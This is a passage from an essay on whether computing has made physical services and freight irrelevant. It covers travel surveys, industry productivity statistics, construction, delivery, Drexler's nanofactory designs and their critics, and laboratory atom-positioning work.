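In Britain, by contrast, people travelled farther each year from the early 1970s to the early 2000s but spent about the same number of hours travelling. The Department for Transport's *NTS 2025* (2026), which summarises the national travel survey, shows both trends. People must have been travelling faster, and they used the extra speed to cover more distance instead of saving time. In 2024 the average person in England travelled 6,082 miles in 362 hours, which is almost exactly an hour a day at under 17 miles an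 hour, including walks. If people respond to faster transport by living farther out, travel time is a poor test of whether the technology has improved, though it is still a fair test of whether the technology has freed anyone's time.

It is unclear whether this changed after 2019. In the American survey, driving fell from 56 minutes a day in 2017 to 41 in 2022, which would support the irrelevance argument if it were real, but most of the drop may be trips that people forgot to report. In 2017 people received a log to fill in on an upcoming day, while in 2022 they reported, mostly online, what they had done the day before. Streetsblog USA, in *Alleged Decline in Transportation Trips Is the Result of Bad Data Analysis* (2024), warned readers not to compare the two years. In a separate survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023), drivers spent 60 minutes a day at the wheel in 2022,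 barely less than in 2021. England had a similar problem in 2025, when most households switched to a digital diary and recorded car trips fell in a way that road traffic counts did not match. Bricka and colleagues, however, think that Americans really were travelling less.

### Cheaper and safer at the same speed

Long-distance travel stopped getting faster before most people owned a computer. Airliners cruise at about the speed of the first Boeing 707s of the late 1950s, and passengers have had no supersonic service since Concorde retired in 2003. The liner *Mauretania* of 1907 could cross the Atlantic at about 25 knots. Most container ships today sail more slowly than that because it saves a lot of fuel. Shipping improved most in port, where cranes now move cargo in a day or so that dockers once spent many days loading by hand.

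That gain reduced costs more than it increased speed, and the same is true of freight on land. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026), output per hour on American long-distance railways grew by 3.3 percent a year from 1987 to 2025, or 3.4-fold overall. The labour cost of a given amount of rail freight was the same in dollars in 2025 as in 1987, while consumer prices nearly tripled. In long-distance trucking, the labour cost rose by 1.4 percent a year, about half the rate of inflation. These figures are only a stand-in for the cost of moving a tonne one kilometre, because shippers also pay for fuel and equipment. Still, they suggest that land freight became considerably cheaper after inflation, without any visible change in truck speeds.

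Cars have improved in ways that travel times don't measure. Graham Heffern, commenting on John Quiggin's 2005 draft, pointed out that carmakers had put their technical gains into size and power, and then into safety and fuel economy. He thought travel time depended mostly on human limits. Cars may also last longer. The average household vehicle in the American survey was 7.7 years old in 1990 and 10.3 in 2022, though high prices for new cars would also raise the average age. Quiggin, replying to another reader, listed fewer road accidents (outside the United States) among the "fairly boring things" that had recently lengthened lives.

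So "slowed to a crawl" is a fair description of progress in speed, though it is too harsh for the rest. None of these gains comes close to the pace of computing.

### What an hour of work produces

For services, economists mostly look at labour productivity, or output per hour of work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics follows 30 service industries. Labour productivity in the median industry has grown by 1.7 percent a year since the series began, but growth varies very widely between industries.

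| American industry, 1987–2025 | Output, % a year | Hours worked, % a year | Output per hour, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone networks | +14.9 | +3.8 | +10.7 |
| Software publishers | +16.2 | +6.0 | +9.7 |
| Travel agents and booking services (from 1997) | +5.2 | −1.8 | +7.2 |
| Long-distance railways | +1.4 | −1.8 | +3.3 |
| Airlines | +2.5 | +0.8 | +1.7 |
| Long-distance trucking | +2.0 | +0.7 | +1.2 |
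| Restaurants | +2.1 | +1.5 | +0.6 |
| Warehouses (from 1992) | +5.1 | +4.6 | +0.4 |
| Newspaper publishers | −4.9 | −4.7 | −0.2 |
| Postal service | −1.4 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Couriers | +0.8 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

Restaurants fit Quiggin's description fairly well. In FRED's *Labor Productivity for Accommodation and Food Services* (2026), a series from the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, output per hour in full-service restaurants rose by only about 20 percent from 1987 to 2019, with no rise between 2005 and 2017. In June 2026 the data showed a 26 percent rise from 2019 to 2024, but in August the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised the series using new census figures, which reduced the rise to about 5 percent. Any remaining gain is partly due to a change in the service. According to WBHM's *Fast-er food*, economists found the biggest gains at restaurants that switched to takeout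 and delivery, whose customers eat and clear up at home.

Output per hour in hair, nail and skin care rose by 55 percent between 1987 and 2005 and had more than doubled by 2022, according to FRED's *Labor Productivity for Other Services (Except Public Administration)* (2025). Statisticians usually calculate the output of such an industry by dividing its sales by a price index, so a salon counts as more productive if it sells more elaborate treatments per hour or if its stylists spend less of the day waiting for customers, even if they cut hair no faster. Quiggin may well be right about how long a haircut takes, but an hour of salon work evidently yields more than it used to, which makes the haircut a weaker example of a stagnant service than economists tend to assume.

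### Construction

Construction is a stronger case for the bottleneck objection. Goolsbee and Syverson (2022), in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, found that value added per worker in American construction was about 40 percent lower in 2020 than in 1970. A later version of their work puts the fall at somewhat over 30 percent. A Goldman Sachs analysis, reported in Lesprom's *US construction labor productivity falls 30% from 1970 to 2024*, found a similar decline through 2024. Labour productivity in manufacturing, which also consists of putting physical things together, rose more than ninefold between 1950 and 2020. The problem is not only American. Construction productivity fell between 1996 and 2019 in 16 of 29 countries with comparable data.

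The measured decline in construction productivity is surprising, and most doubts about it concern prices. After 1970 the official price index for construction rose by about 5.5 percent a year, against 3.4 percent for the whole economy. If economists use the general price index instead, the decline disappears. But Goolsbee and Syverson also counted the houses that each worker built, which requires no price index, and found the same stagnation or decline. As another check, Potter (2025) suggests tracking construction costs directly, which avoids estimating inflation or hours. The construction index may also miss improvements in insulation and materials. The Richmond Fed's *Five Decades of Decline* reviews a study that estimated this effect in three ways and found it was at most half a percentage point a year. A correction of that size would make productivity flat instead of falling, but its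 growth would still trail the rest of the economy by nearly two percentage points a year.

The Richmond Fed finds land-use regulation a plausible explanation for construction's slow progress. Lack of equipment does not explain it, since the industry's capital grew slightly faster than the economy's. Houses built per worker showed no trend from 1900 to 1940, boomed after the war, and fell after 1970 as local rules tightened. Large projects became hard to get approved, so builders stayed small, and small builders have little reason to invest in new methods. If this is right, construction is not inherently slow, since it outpaced the whole economy for two decades, and better machines might not help much because builders would still need permits.

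Other industries need buildings, so they cannot bypass slow progress in construction the way Kurzweil's stream flows around stones. One study cited by the Richmond Fed attributes about a third of the decline in the trend growth of American GDP since the Second World War to construction. Goolsbee and Syverson calculate that if construction productivity had grown by 1 percent a year since 1970, productivity across the economy would now be about 10 percent higher.

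### Hospitals, schools and the problem of quality

Measured productivity in American private hospitals grew by 0.1 percent a year from 1993 to 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Community Hospitals Labor Productivity* (2026). Many new treatments were introduced in those decades, but the figure can reflect almost none of their benefit, because the bureau counts patient stays and visits, weighted by how intensive the treatment is, and has no data on how well patients recover. Better medicine can even make a hospital look less productive. When surgeons learn to do an operation without an overnight stay, the easier patients go home the same day, and those who still stay overnight need more staff time each.

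Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) tries to account for quality by adjusting health output for survival after surgery, waiting times and patients' satisfaction with their doctors, and school output for exam results and pupils' well-being. It then compares output with all inputs, not labour alone. On this measure, productivity in 2023 was 7.7 percent below its 2019 level in health care and 4.4 percent below in education. Without the quality adjustment, education was only 1.6 percent below. The Productivity Institute's *Public sector productivity* explains that pupils' results also depend on home life and motivation, so the adjustment may credit or blame schools for both. Newer ONS figures show that productivity across all public services was still 2.9 percent below its pre-pandemic level in 2025.

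More than a third of British public services have no measure of output. In defence, for example, the ONS assumes that output grows exactly as fast as inputs. Productivity growth is therefore zero by definition, so the figure is not evidence that the sector is stagnant.

Computing is measured much more generously. Commenting on John Quiggin's 2012 repost, the economist JW Mason noted that the dollar value of America's stock of computers rose by just 3 percent between 2001 and 2011, while the official index of its quantity rose by 133 percent. Nearly all the measured growth came from adjusting for better machines. Similarly, when a reader asked about the source of Quiggin's figure of 70 percent a year for communications, he answered that he had used the speed of modems. But a modem that is a hundred times faster does not make a letter from a friend a hundred times more valuable.

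Part of the gap between fast and slow sectors therefore comes from how statisticians measure them, though it is hard to say how much. In construction, where economists have tried to estimate the effect, it was at most half a percentage point a year. Even if it were five times as large for hospitals, they would still be far behind mobile phone networks.

### Books, records and letters

Slow progress in a service is not evidence against the irrelevance argument if people are giving up the service. For example, the text that took six weeks to reach Quiggin as a printed book now arrives as a download.

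Tom T. was probably right in 2005 that the law had delayed Quiggin's book, and the history of online music suggests that the pattern is general. People could swap songs over the Internet with Napster in 1999, but Apple did not open its online music store until 2003, after long negotiations with record companies. In both cases, sending the file was technically easy years before anyone could lawfully buy it. This fits More's view that organisations determine how fast change happens, and a forecaster who watched only the technology would have expected the change too early. Tom T.'s remedy, a local publisher, is a small version of making goods on the spot, since the text is sent as data and a nearby printer supplies the paper and ink.

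The amount of physical work that remains varies a lot. Printed books still outsell electronic ones, so publishers still ship them to people who could have downloaded them. Companies have almost stopped pressing, trucking and shelving discs of music and film. Netflix began by posting DVDs to customers and closed that service in 2023, long after becoming a streaming company. But musicians still tour with trucks full of equipment.

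The statistics are clearest for newspapers and letters. At the rates in the table, American newspaper publishers cut their output by about 85 percent between 1987 and 2025, and their hours of work by nearly as much. Postal service output fell by about 40 percent, and since 2019 it has been falling by 5 percent a year. But postal workers' hours have not fallen nearly as fast, presumably because a carrier has to walk the same street whether the bag is full or half empty. Replacing most of a physical service can make what remains less productive.

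Travel agents' measured output quadrupled between 1997 and 2025 while their working hours fell by about 40 percent, as customers began booking online. Software eliminated much of the clerical work of arranging a trip, but passengers still had to fly.

### Meetings and commutes

Kurzweil argued that virtual meetings were replacing travel, but telecommunication can also create new trips. People who can cheaply keep in touch with distant friends and suppliers may visit them more, and someone who saves an hour of commuting by working at home may spend it driving somewhere else.

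US airline output rose by 2.5 percent a year from 1987 to 2025, reaching about two and a half times its 1987 level, while email, the web and free video calls arrived. If these technologies replaced some trips, they didn't replace enough to stop the growth. The growth doesn't show that they created trips, because incomes and fares also affect how much people fly. Since 2019 growth has slowed to 1.1 percent a year, which could be because of video meetings or just the pandemic.

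The evidence for replacement is much better for commuting, but it took a long time to appear. American workers made an average of 368 vehicle trips a year to and from work in 1969, 354 in 2001 and 339 in 2017. By 2017 office workers had been able to send documents from home for two decades, with little effect on commuting. In 2022 the average was 261. Bricka and colleagues caution that many employers had not yet recalled their staff, and the survey's change of method is another reason to be careful. However, the English digital diary apparently missed no commutes, although it missed many car trips and short walks, so the American fall in commuting is easier to believe than the fall in driving as a whole. At 27 minutes a trip, 78 fewer trips would save each worker about 35 hours a year.

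England has firmer figures for 2024, the last year in which everyone filled in the survey's diary on paper. Highways Magazine's *National Transport Survey commuting feels long Covid effect* reports that commuting trips were 21 percent below their 2019 level and still falling, and shopping trips were 8 percent below. Yet people made only 3 percent fewer trips in total, travelled 6 percent fewer miles and spent only 2 percent less time travelling. The drop in commuting and shopping trips seems to be larger than the total drop, so people probably made somewhat more trips for other reasons. Remote work has replaced a good deal of commuting but has barely reduced the hour a day that people spend travelling.

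People who still commute have seen no lasting reduction in travel time. The average American journey to work fell to 25.6 minutes in 2021 but was back up to 27.2 by 2024, according to census figures in Newswav's *Affordable housing is to blame for your long and costly commute*. Commuting makes up only about 30 percent of the miles that American households drive, so if every worker stayed home permanently and nothing else changed, about 70 percent of that driving would remain.

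### What online shopping did to freight

Shopping also moved online, but the goods still had to be physically delivered. Bricka and colleagues found that Americans were ordering more for home delivery in 2022 and making fewer trips themselves. They leave it to further research to determine whether delivery vans now account for a larger share of the miles driven.

Hours worked in American warehouses have more than quadrupled since 1992, and couriers' hours have more than tripled since 1987. The two industries employed 3.2 million people in 2025, about five times as many as software publishing. Computing made ordering so easy that it greatly increased demand for delivery, a slow physical service. By the official measure, couriers' output per hour has fallen by nearly 60 percent since 1987. Their labour cost per unit of output has risen faster than in any other industry in the release, which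 makes them an extreme case of the cost disease.

A fall of 60 percent is hard to take literally. Some of it may be real, since delivering to a front door takes longer per parcel than leaving thirty at an office. Some may come from the price index, if it misses the discounts that large shippers negotiate. The figures also count couriers' hours as labour but not the time shoppers used to spend driving to the store and back. A van that stops at a hundred houses may well save a hundred trips, so the total time spent fetching goods could have fallen even as paid hours rose. That would matter more than couriers' productivity for the question of how people spend their days.

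### How much computing has replaced

Where computing has replaced a product or service outright, buyers wanted the information it carried, such as text, recorded sound, pictures, messages or bookings, rather than the paper, disc or envelope. Computing has also partly replaced going to an office, for people whose work consists of handling such information. It has so far replaced very little that people eat, wear, live in or need someone to do to their bodies.

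No official category of spending matches the goods and services that computing has replaced, but employment gives a rough idea of their size. Working back from today's staff and the changes in hours, we can estimate that American newspaper, magazine and book publishing and the postal service employed about 1.6 million people in 1987, or 1.6 percent of all payroll jobs. That figure leaves out recorded music, video rental and photographic processing, but it includes work on books and parcels, many of which computing has not replaced. A reasonable guess is that the replaced goods and services had made up 2 to 4 percent of spending. By comparison, health care had 10.9 percent of American payroll jobs in 2023, and construction was about 4.5 percent of GDP in 2024.

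The share also shrinks as replacement succeeds. Jed Harris, another commenter in 2005, gave lighting as the classic example, because its efficiency improved exponentially and people spent less on it. A commenter called Paul concluded that whatever resists automation must wither for the Singularity to come, and he saw this as a necessary part of the idea, not an objection to it. In the American figures up to 2025, newspapers and letters have withered, but restaurants, which employ 11 million people, have added hours at 1.5 percent a year since 1987.

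## What designs for assembling goods from atoms promise and what they leave scarce

Computing has mostly replaced goods whose buyers wanted information. To deliver shoes and furniture as data too, a machine would have to turn a file into a solid object wherever someone wants one. That is the aim of atomically precise manufacturing, which Eric Drexler proposed in *Engines of Creation* in 1986. A later edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2023), describes technology as a way of arranging atoms, which can form soil, air and water or, arranged differently, ripe strawberries.

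Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) imagines microscopic machines that copy themselves. Freitas and Merkle, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), quote its estimate that a machine of a billion atoms, placing a million atoms a second, could copy itself in about a quarter of an hour. Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) turns to a more conservative design, a factory whose machines stay in place. According to a review on the website Fourmilab, his *Radical Abundance* (2013), written for general readers, describes a garage-sized factory that could make cars, motorboats and furniture much as a laser printer prints documents.

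In Quiggin's account, Singularity believers expect to make whatever they want from raw atoms. Drexler claims less. In Open Philanthropy's interview notes, *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), he rejects the idea of a "universal assembler" that could make any possible object. His factory would start from small molecules of common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon, but he thinks it could make everything modern industry makes, and more.

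### From feedstock to finished product

In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a fluid and react when they happen to collide in the right way. Drexler's factory would hold each reactive molecule and bring it to a chosen spot, so it could react only there. Chemists call this mechanosynthesis.

The factory in *Nanosystems* takes in a solution of small organic molecules. A sorting mechanism picks out the useful ones and turns them all to face the same way. Belts and rollers then carry them past a growing workpiece, and at each station a tool presses a few atoms onto it. These "molecular mills" are fast but inflexible, because each station repeats a single operation. They make blocks about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, which robot arms join into larger blocks, and larger arms join those. Freitas and Merkle describe ten stages, each with larger and slower machines than the last. The factory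 weighs about a kilogram and makes a product of about the same weight, measuring about 20 centimetres, in about an hour.

Such output seems less absurd given how quickly a very small machine can handle its own weight in material. The smallest arm in the design is a ten-thousandth of a millimetre long and, with its supports, contains about ten million atoms. If it places a million atoms a second, it handles its own weight in ten seconds. Phoenix (2003) points out in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* that one arm would still take more than a billion years to build a gram. Making a kilogram of diamond in an hour would require about 14 quadrillion arms working at once, but together they would weigh only about three grams.

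Phoenix wrote his paper because he found gaps in *Nanosystems*, which gives the factory's layout only in general terms and does not specify the assembly operations, the robots or their controls. In his version, each fabricator makes a block 200 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and machines join eight blocks into one twice as wide. Nineteen rounds of this produce a block about ten centimetres wide. Phoenix thought present-day engineers could design nearly all of this factory. The exception is the fabricator, which does the chemistry. He assumes that it exists and notes that nobody had a complete design for one.

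### Where the performance figures come from

The output of a kilogram an hour per kilogram of machinery and the error rates are all calculations. Drexler calculated that a mature system would make one mistake in 10^15 operations. For a much simpler early machine, he thought one in 10^8 would be enough. A popular account from 1991 gives one in a trillion and adds that large products might have "just a few atoms out of place".

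That last phrase is too optimistic. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms, so one error in a trillion would leave some 50 trillion atoms misplaced. Most would do no harm in a chair, but a misplaced atom could jam a tiny gear. A solid diamond block the size the mills make has about 180 billion atoms. At one error in 10^15, about one block in 6,000 would contain a mistake, and the factory could discard that block if it detected the fault. At one in a trillion, about one block in six would be faulty. At one in 10^8, every block would have well over a thousand errors.

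The closest available measurements are of the ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins in cells. A bacterial ribosome adds about 20 links a second to a protein chain and gets roughly one in several thousand wrong. Drexler's mature arm would work about 50,000 times as fast and at least a hundred billion times as reliably. These ratios show how far his calculations go beyond anything biologists have observed, but they don't refute him, because a ribosome is a floppy machine in warm water and his arm is a stiff one in a vacuum.

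Waste heat follows the same pattern. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999) puts the heat from working machinery of this kind at about a megawatt per kilogram, roughly the power of ten family cars. Most of a factory's weight would be casing, plumbing and slower machines, so the factory as a whole would give off much less heat per kilogram. *Nanosystems* allows 3 megajoules (MJ) of waste heat per kilogram of product, so a factory making a kilogram an hour would give off about 830 watts, less than a toaster uses.

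Drexler chose designs whose behaviour he could calculate. Their stiff, diamond-like parts hardly bend, so small errors in a simulation matter little, whereas proteins fold in ways that are hard to predict. But Drexler (2013), in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, admits that the same stiff structures "will be among the most challenging synthetic targets". For now, the designs that engineers can model with confidence are not the ones they have a good chance of building soon.

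### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were impossible. In a chemical reaction, he wrote, each atom's position depends on all the atoms around it. A machine building goods atom by atom would therefore need an arm for each of many atoms, and that many arms would not fit in a space a nanometre wide. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which an atom would often stick to the arm carrying it and could not be released in the right place. He considered both problems fundamental.

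Drexler replied later that year with several colleagues, including Freitas and Merkle. They wrote that many reactions involve only two molecules, so a machine can fix one in place and hold the other with a single tool, without gripping every atom separately. They accepted that stickiness would spoil some reactions but saw no reason to think it would spoil all of them, so a designer could choose reactions that it would not spoil. Their best example was the ribosome, which assembles molecules in a programmed order. They argued that neither problem can be fundamental because the ribosome has neither.

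They also disputed Smalley's arithmetic, which assumed an assembler placing a billion atoms a second, a thousand times the rate in *Nanosystems*. They said the machinery would overheat and fall apart within milliseconds at that speed.

The two men debated again in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley now agreed that the fingers he had described could not work and that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry. But he said that enzymes need water and that living things have never made steel, copper, titanium or a crystal of silicon. He asked what chemistry could do the same job without water. Drexler answered that his factory needed neither enzymes nor solvents, because a machine that keeps molecules apart until they are in position prevents most unwanted reactions, and he cited the calculations in *Nanosystems* as evidence. Smalley accused him of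 living in "a pretend world" and replied that two molecules pushed together would usually form the wrong product.

The ribosome disproves Smalley's original claim. Even the physicist Richard Jones, who doubts Drexler's mechanical approach, accepts in Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* that cells prove advanced nanotechnology possible in principle. But the ribosome only strings amino acids into chains, which is far from building a diamond gear in a vacuum. Smalley later asked a good question about which reactions would work in dry conditions. Drexler answered it with theory, but only experiments can settle it, one reaction at a time.

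### What the National Research Council concluded

In 2003 the US Congress asked for a study of whether molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves as water molecules do when they freeze, could work as a manufacturing method. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) found it feasible for materials and for devices of moderate complexity. It fails for very complex products because mistakes aren't corrected and each added part raises the chance of a fatal one.

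The committee then went beyond its instructions and considered factories like Drexler's. It found that his arguments used accepted science and named no law of physics that they broke. But experimenters had not demonstrated many of the key ideas, and the designs called for tools that did not exist. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it. The committee concluded that the range of reactions, the error rates, the speed and the energy efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

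The report compares Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket and to studies of space elevators. The first satellite reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison leaves open whether Drexler's designs will work. Drexler later cited the report as a review of his results and wrote that conservative analysis "shows" that high-output factories can work, a stronger conclusion than the committee reached.

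Biological chemistry also depends less on water than Smalley claimed. The committee noted that the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis does not work in a watery environment. It also calculated that chipmakers would reach atomic precision in about 40 years, around 2046, if they kept halving the size of their smallest features every five years. That is close to Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, but the committee warned that actual progress depended on things nobody could predict. Even if chipmakers reached that precision on schedule, a method for drawing patterns on silicon would not let manufacturers assemble goods such as cars.

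### A car made at home

Freitas (2006), in *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, imagines a working nanofactory in every home. Each weighs 10 kilograms, costs $4,400 and makes a kilogram of goods an hour from piped acetylene or propane. He estimates that the goods would cost about a dollar a kilogram: 70 cents for the gas, 10 cents for the machine, and 20 cents for taxes, fees and licences.

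A large car weighs about 2,000 kilograms today. Freitas thinks one made of diamond-like material might weigh 200, though he notes that nobody had yet designed one in detail. His machine would need 200 hours, or just over eight days, to make the parts. The machine is much smaller than a car, so the owner would have to join the parts, unless the car could unfold itself, as Phoenix proposes for large products.

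The energy needed is harder to state because the published figures differ so much. Turning hydrocarbon gas into diamond releases energy because the process burns off the hydrogen. Freitas reports a gross figure of 17 MJ per kilogram, the best-supported number in the subject, since chemists have measured the heat such reactions give off. *Nanosystems* gives an expected surplus of 12 MJ after losses. Assembling the parts into larger structures would probably take about 13 MJ per kilogram, which would use up the surplus. On these figures, the car would need hardly any outside electricity.

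Less favourable assumptions change the result completely:

| Where the energy goes | MJ per kg | Total for the car, kWh | Average power over 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling ready-made parts | 13 | 720 | 3.6 kW |
| Chemistry that wastes energy freely | 100 | 5,600 | 28 kW |
| Making the carbon from air | 165–330 | 9,200–18,300 | 46–92 kW |
| An early, inefficient assembler | 3.8 million | 211 million | 1.1 million kW |

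Drexler's lowest figure for the chemistry is a thousandth of the 100 MJ in the table, but it requires steps that are almost perfectly reversible. Merkle, a supporter, has remarked that nearly all actual proposals waste a lot of energy. At 100 MJ, the car would take about half as much electricity as an average American home uses in a year. An older house with a 100-amp supply can draw only 24 of the 28 kilowatts needed, so its owner would have to build the car more slowly. Nearly all of the 28 kilowatts would end up as heat, about as much as a large domestic furnace gives off at full power.

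The row for air starts from the theoretical minimum of 33 MJ to recover a kilogram of carbon from carbon dioxide. In the 2015 interview, Drexler guessed that real equipment might need five or ten times the minimum. The equipment would also have to remove all the carbon dioxide from nearly a million cubic metres of air. The last row comes from a design by Freitas and Merkle for an assembler that would use only about 0.001 percent of its energy productively. The assembler would take the whole output of a large nuclear reactor for those eight days, at a cost of about $20 million. They expected later designs to do much better, but the early ones would have to be built first.

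Faster production needs more power. At the rate in *Nanosystems*, a 200-kilogram factory in the garage could make the car in an hour. Even at 13 MJ per kilogram, it would draw 720 kilowatts, about 15 times what a modern American house can take from the grid.

### Which freight would disappear

A car made at home still needs its material delivered. For 200 kilograms of carbon, the pipe has to deliver about 217 kilograms of acetylene, whose hydrogen leaves as roughly 150 kilograms of water. Piping this gas is still a large improvement on moving a two-tonne car by ship and then truck, and most of the saving comes from the lighter design.

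The irrelevance argument is strongest for finished goods. Clothes, tools, toys and furniture could all be made on site from design files and gas. Warehouses and couriers mostly handle these goods, so they would have less work, as would many shops. But finished goods are a small part of freight by weight. Most of those shipped by sea travel in containers, and containers carry only about a sixth of seaborne tonnage. Oil, gas and coal make up around two-fifths.

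Home factories would not replace fuel directly, and running them on propane would add to demand for it. But they might replace fuel indirectly. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, predicts in *From Feynman to Nanofactories* that solar cells will be cheap and tough enough to pave roads with. Electricity would then travel by wire, so tankers and coal trains would have much less to carry.

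Shipments of ore would depend on how well carbon can replace metal. Drexler notes that a modern processor contains about a third of all the non-radioactive elements, but he believes that far fewer would do, because manufacturers chose many of them to suit present methods. Carbon nanotubes could serve as wires, for instance. He also lists copper as a conductor, so some mines would probably stay open.

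Sand, gravel, stone and cement are among the heaviest cargoes. Freitas thinks a house could use a tenth of the material it does now, with water, dirt or stone as ballast against the wind. Builders could get that ballast on the site. But embankments and dams work because they are bulky and heavy, so stronger materials can't replace much of what goes into them.

Food is more doubtful. Freitas expects home factories to make it, with no saving in weight, but the designs in *Nanosystems* are for hard, dry solids, and an apple is soft, wet and full of cells. Most of an apple's weight is water, which the kitchen tap could supply. Freitas also expects food and other nondurables to become only five times cheaper, compared with about 100 times for durable goods, because farming already uses living cells to do the molecular work.

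The amount of water families use would hardly change. An American family uses about a tonne a day, while Freitas puts a family's food and other nondurables at 1.6 tonnes a year. People want water itself, so a factory can't make a lighter substitute. Better filters might let homes reuse more of it.

Assembling goods from atoms would reduce the number of deliveries proportionally more than the tonnage moved. The number of deliveries matters more to how people spend their days, because a parcel van needs far more workers per tonne than a pipe or a bulk carrier.

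### What would stay scarce

Supporters of assembling goods from atoms never promised an end to scarcity. *Limits and Downsides*, from the Foresight Institute, states that in the end "solid constraints will limit human action." *The Spiral of Capability*, also from the institute, lists energy, raw materials, sites, insurance and waste disposal among the costs of every unit a factory makes.

Chemistry cannot turn one element into another, so a home without phosphorus or copper nearby would have to bring it in from elsewhere. Freitas found that even common elements are expensive as pure gases, the form his factory needs. In that form, silicon cost $110 a kilogram, phosphorus $354 and germanium $1,150. Acetylene sold for about $18 a kilogram, compared with the 70 cents he assumes for feedstock, because it explodes easily and the law requires special tanks.

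Drexler suggests that people far from any industry could extract what they need from local soil and air. This would do the most to make freight irrelevant, but Freitas expects governments to forbid it. He argues that a private machine that turns air into solid goods is too close to one that could feed on air and copy itself without limit. If he is right, homes would still rely on piped supplies because of the law, even after the technology had made them unnecessary.

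Energy also takes land. Freitas assumes that solar panels deliver an average of 12.5 watts per square metre. A home factory that ran half the time would make 4,400 kilograms a year. At 13 MJ per kilogram, it would need about 145 square metres of panels, the size of a house roof. At 100 MJ per kilogram, it would need more than 1,100 square metres. Land is scarce for homes too, and Freitas expects that people who save money on building a house may spend it outbidding each other for a good location.

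Heat limits how much machinery the whole planet can run. Freitas estimates that the Earth could safely absorb the heat from only about 10 kilograms of active machinery per person. A household factory would fit within that limit, but goods full of tiny motors and computers might not.

The Foresight Institute puts raw materials and energy at tens of cents per kilogram and says designs might become the largest cost. Copying a design costs almost nothing, but inventing one takes work, and its owner can charge for it. As with online music, licensing could delay home-made products for years. The products would also need approval. A new car, for example, would presumably still have to pass a crash test before it could be driven on public roads. Freitas expects the factories themselves to face safety inspections, registration and compulsory insurance, and to have locks that prevent people from making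 weapons or more factories.

Services made up 58 percent of American consumer spending in 2005. Freitas calculates that if his factories spread over 20 years while service prices kept rising at 4 percent a year, services would make up 95.5 percent and durable goods 0.1 percent. This is an extreme form of Baumol's cost disease. If service prices stayed at their 2005 level, the same purchases would cost 36 percent less, so consumers could afford about 1.6 times as much. Even if all goods were free, they could afford only 1.7 times as much. That would greatly improve living standards, but ordinary growth of 2 percent a year achieves the same gain in under 30 years.

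Freitas gives the example of a restaurant. A chef might make every dish with a machine in the kitchen, using recipes that specify each molecule, but guests would still be paying for the room, the variety and the waiter. He also suggests that the factories could build robots cheaply, and that if the robots could do most service work, its price would collapse as well. Whether robots could do that work depends more on how well they can think and move than on placing atoms.

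## What laboratories have built with atomic precision

Nobody has built a factory like the one in *Nanosystems*. But physicists have moved single atoms since 1990, and since late 2025 a company in Ottawa has reported the first steps of the dry chemistry that such a factory would need. Other chemists have made far more material using molecules that assemble themselves in water.

### Sliding atoms across a surface

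Most of the work on single atoms relies on the scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a needle less than a nanometre above a surface. Electrons leak across the gap, and the current changes so steeply with distance that it reveals individual atoms. The needle can also drag atoms, and in 1990 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer used this to spell the name of their employer, IBM, with 35 xenon atoms on nickel.

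AI now drags molecules into position at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States*, scattered carbon monoxide molecules on copper at about −263 °C. Image-recognition software finds the molecules and assigns each one to a target. A second program, trained with rewards for moves that ended near the target, chooses the voltage, current and speed. A molecule counts as placed if it lands within 0.3 nanometres of its target, slightly more than the distance between neighbouring copper atoms.

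The largest structure was a lattice of 37 molecules. According to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), building it took 25 hours and about 900 moves of roughly a minute each. That is about 24 moves per molecule. A person still had to step in when the needle's tip changed shape.

Thirty-six years after IBM positioned 35 atoms, a state-of-the-art system placed 37 molecules. That comparison somewhat understates progress, because in 2016 Dutch physicists stored a kilobyte of data by shifting thousands of gaps in a layer of chlorine atoms. But all these patterns are one layer thick, and the carbon monoxide molecules only rest on the copper, so they would drift out of place if it warmed up.

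### Removing hydrogen from silicon

Because silicon atoms bond too strongly for a needle to slide them around, researchers coat the silicon with hydrogen and use current from the needle to knock off chosen hydrogen atoms. *Model-based Control of the Scanning Tunneling Microscope* (2023) describes this method. Each removal leaves a reactive spot. If researchers then let in a gas such as phosphine, a phosphorus atom can bond there and become part of the crystal. Physicists first placed single phosphorus atoms this way in 2003 and have since made transistors whose working part is one atom.

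Schofield, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices*, put the speed at about 100 hydrogen atoms a second with atomic precision and about 1,000 without it. The faster mode draws lines 4 to 5 nanometres wide with rough edges (*Constant di/dz Scanning Tunneling Microscopy*, 2024).

Errors are common but don't always ruin the result. *Robust incorporation in multi-donor patches created using atomic-precision advanced manufacturing* (2022) compares the intended pattern with the hydrogen atoms that a needle actually removed from windows three nanometres wide. In simulations, the chemistry that followed often corrected the mistakes. *Passivation of dangling bonds on hydrogenated Si(100)-2×1* (2017) shows that researchers can also replace a hydrogen atom removed by mistake.

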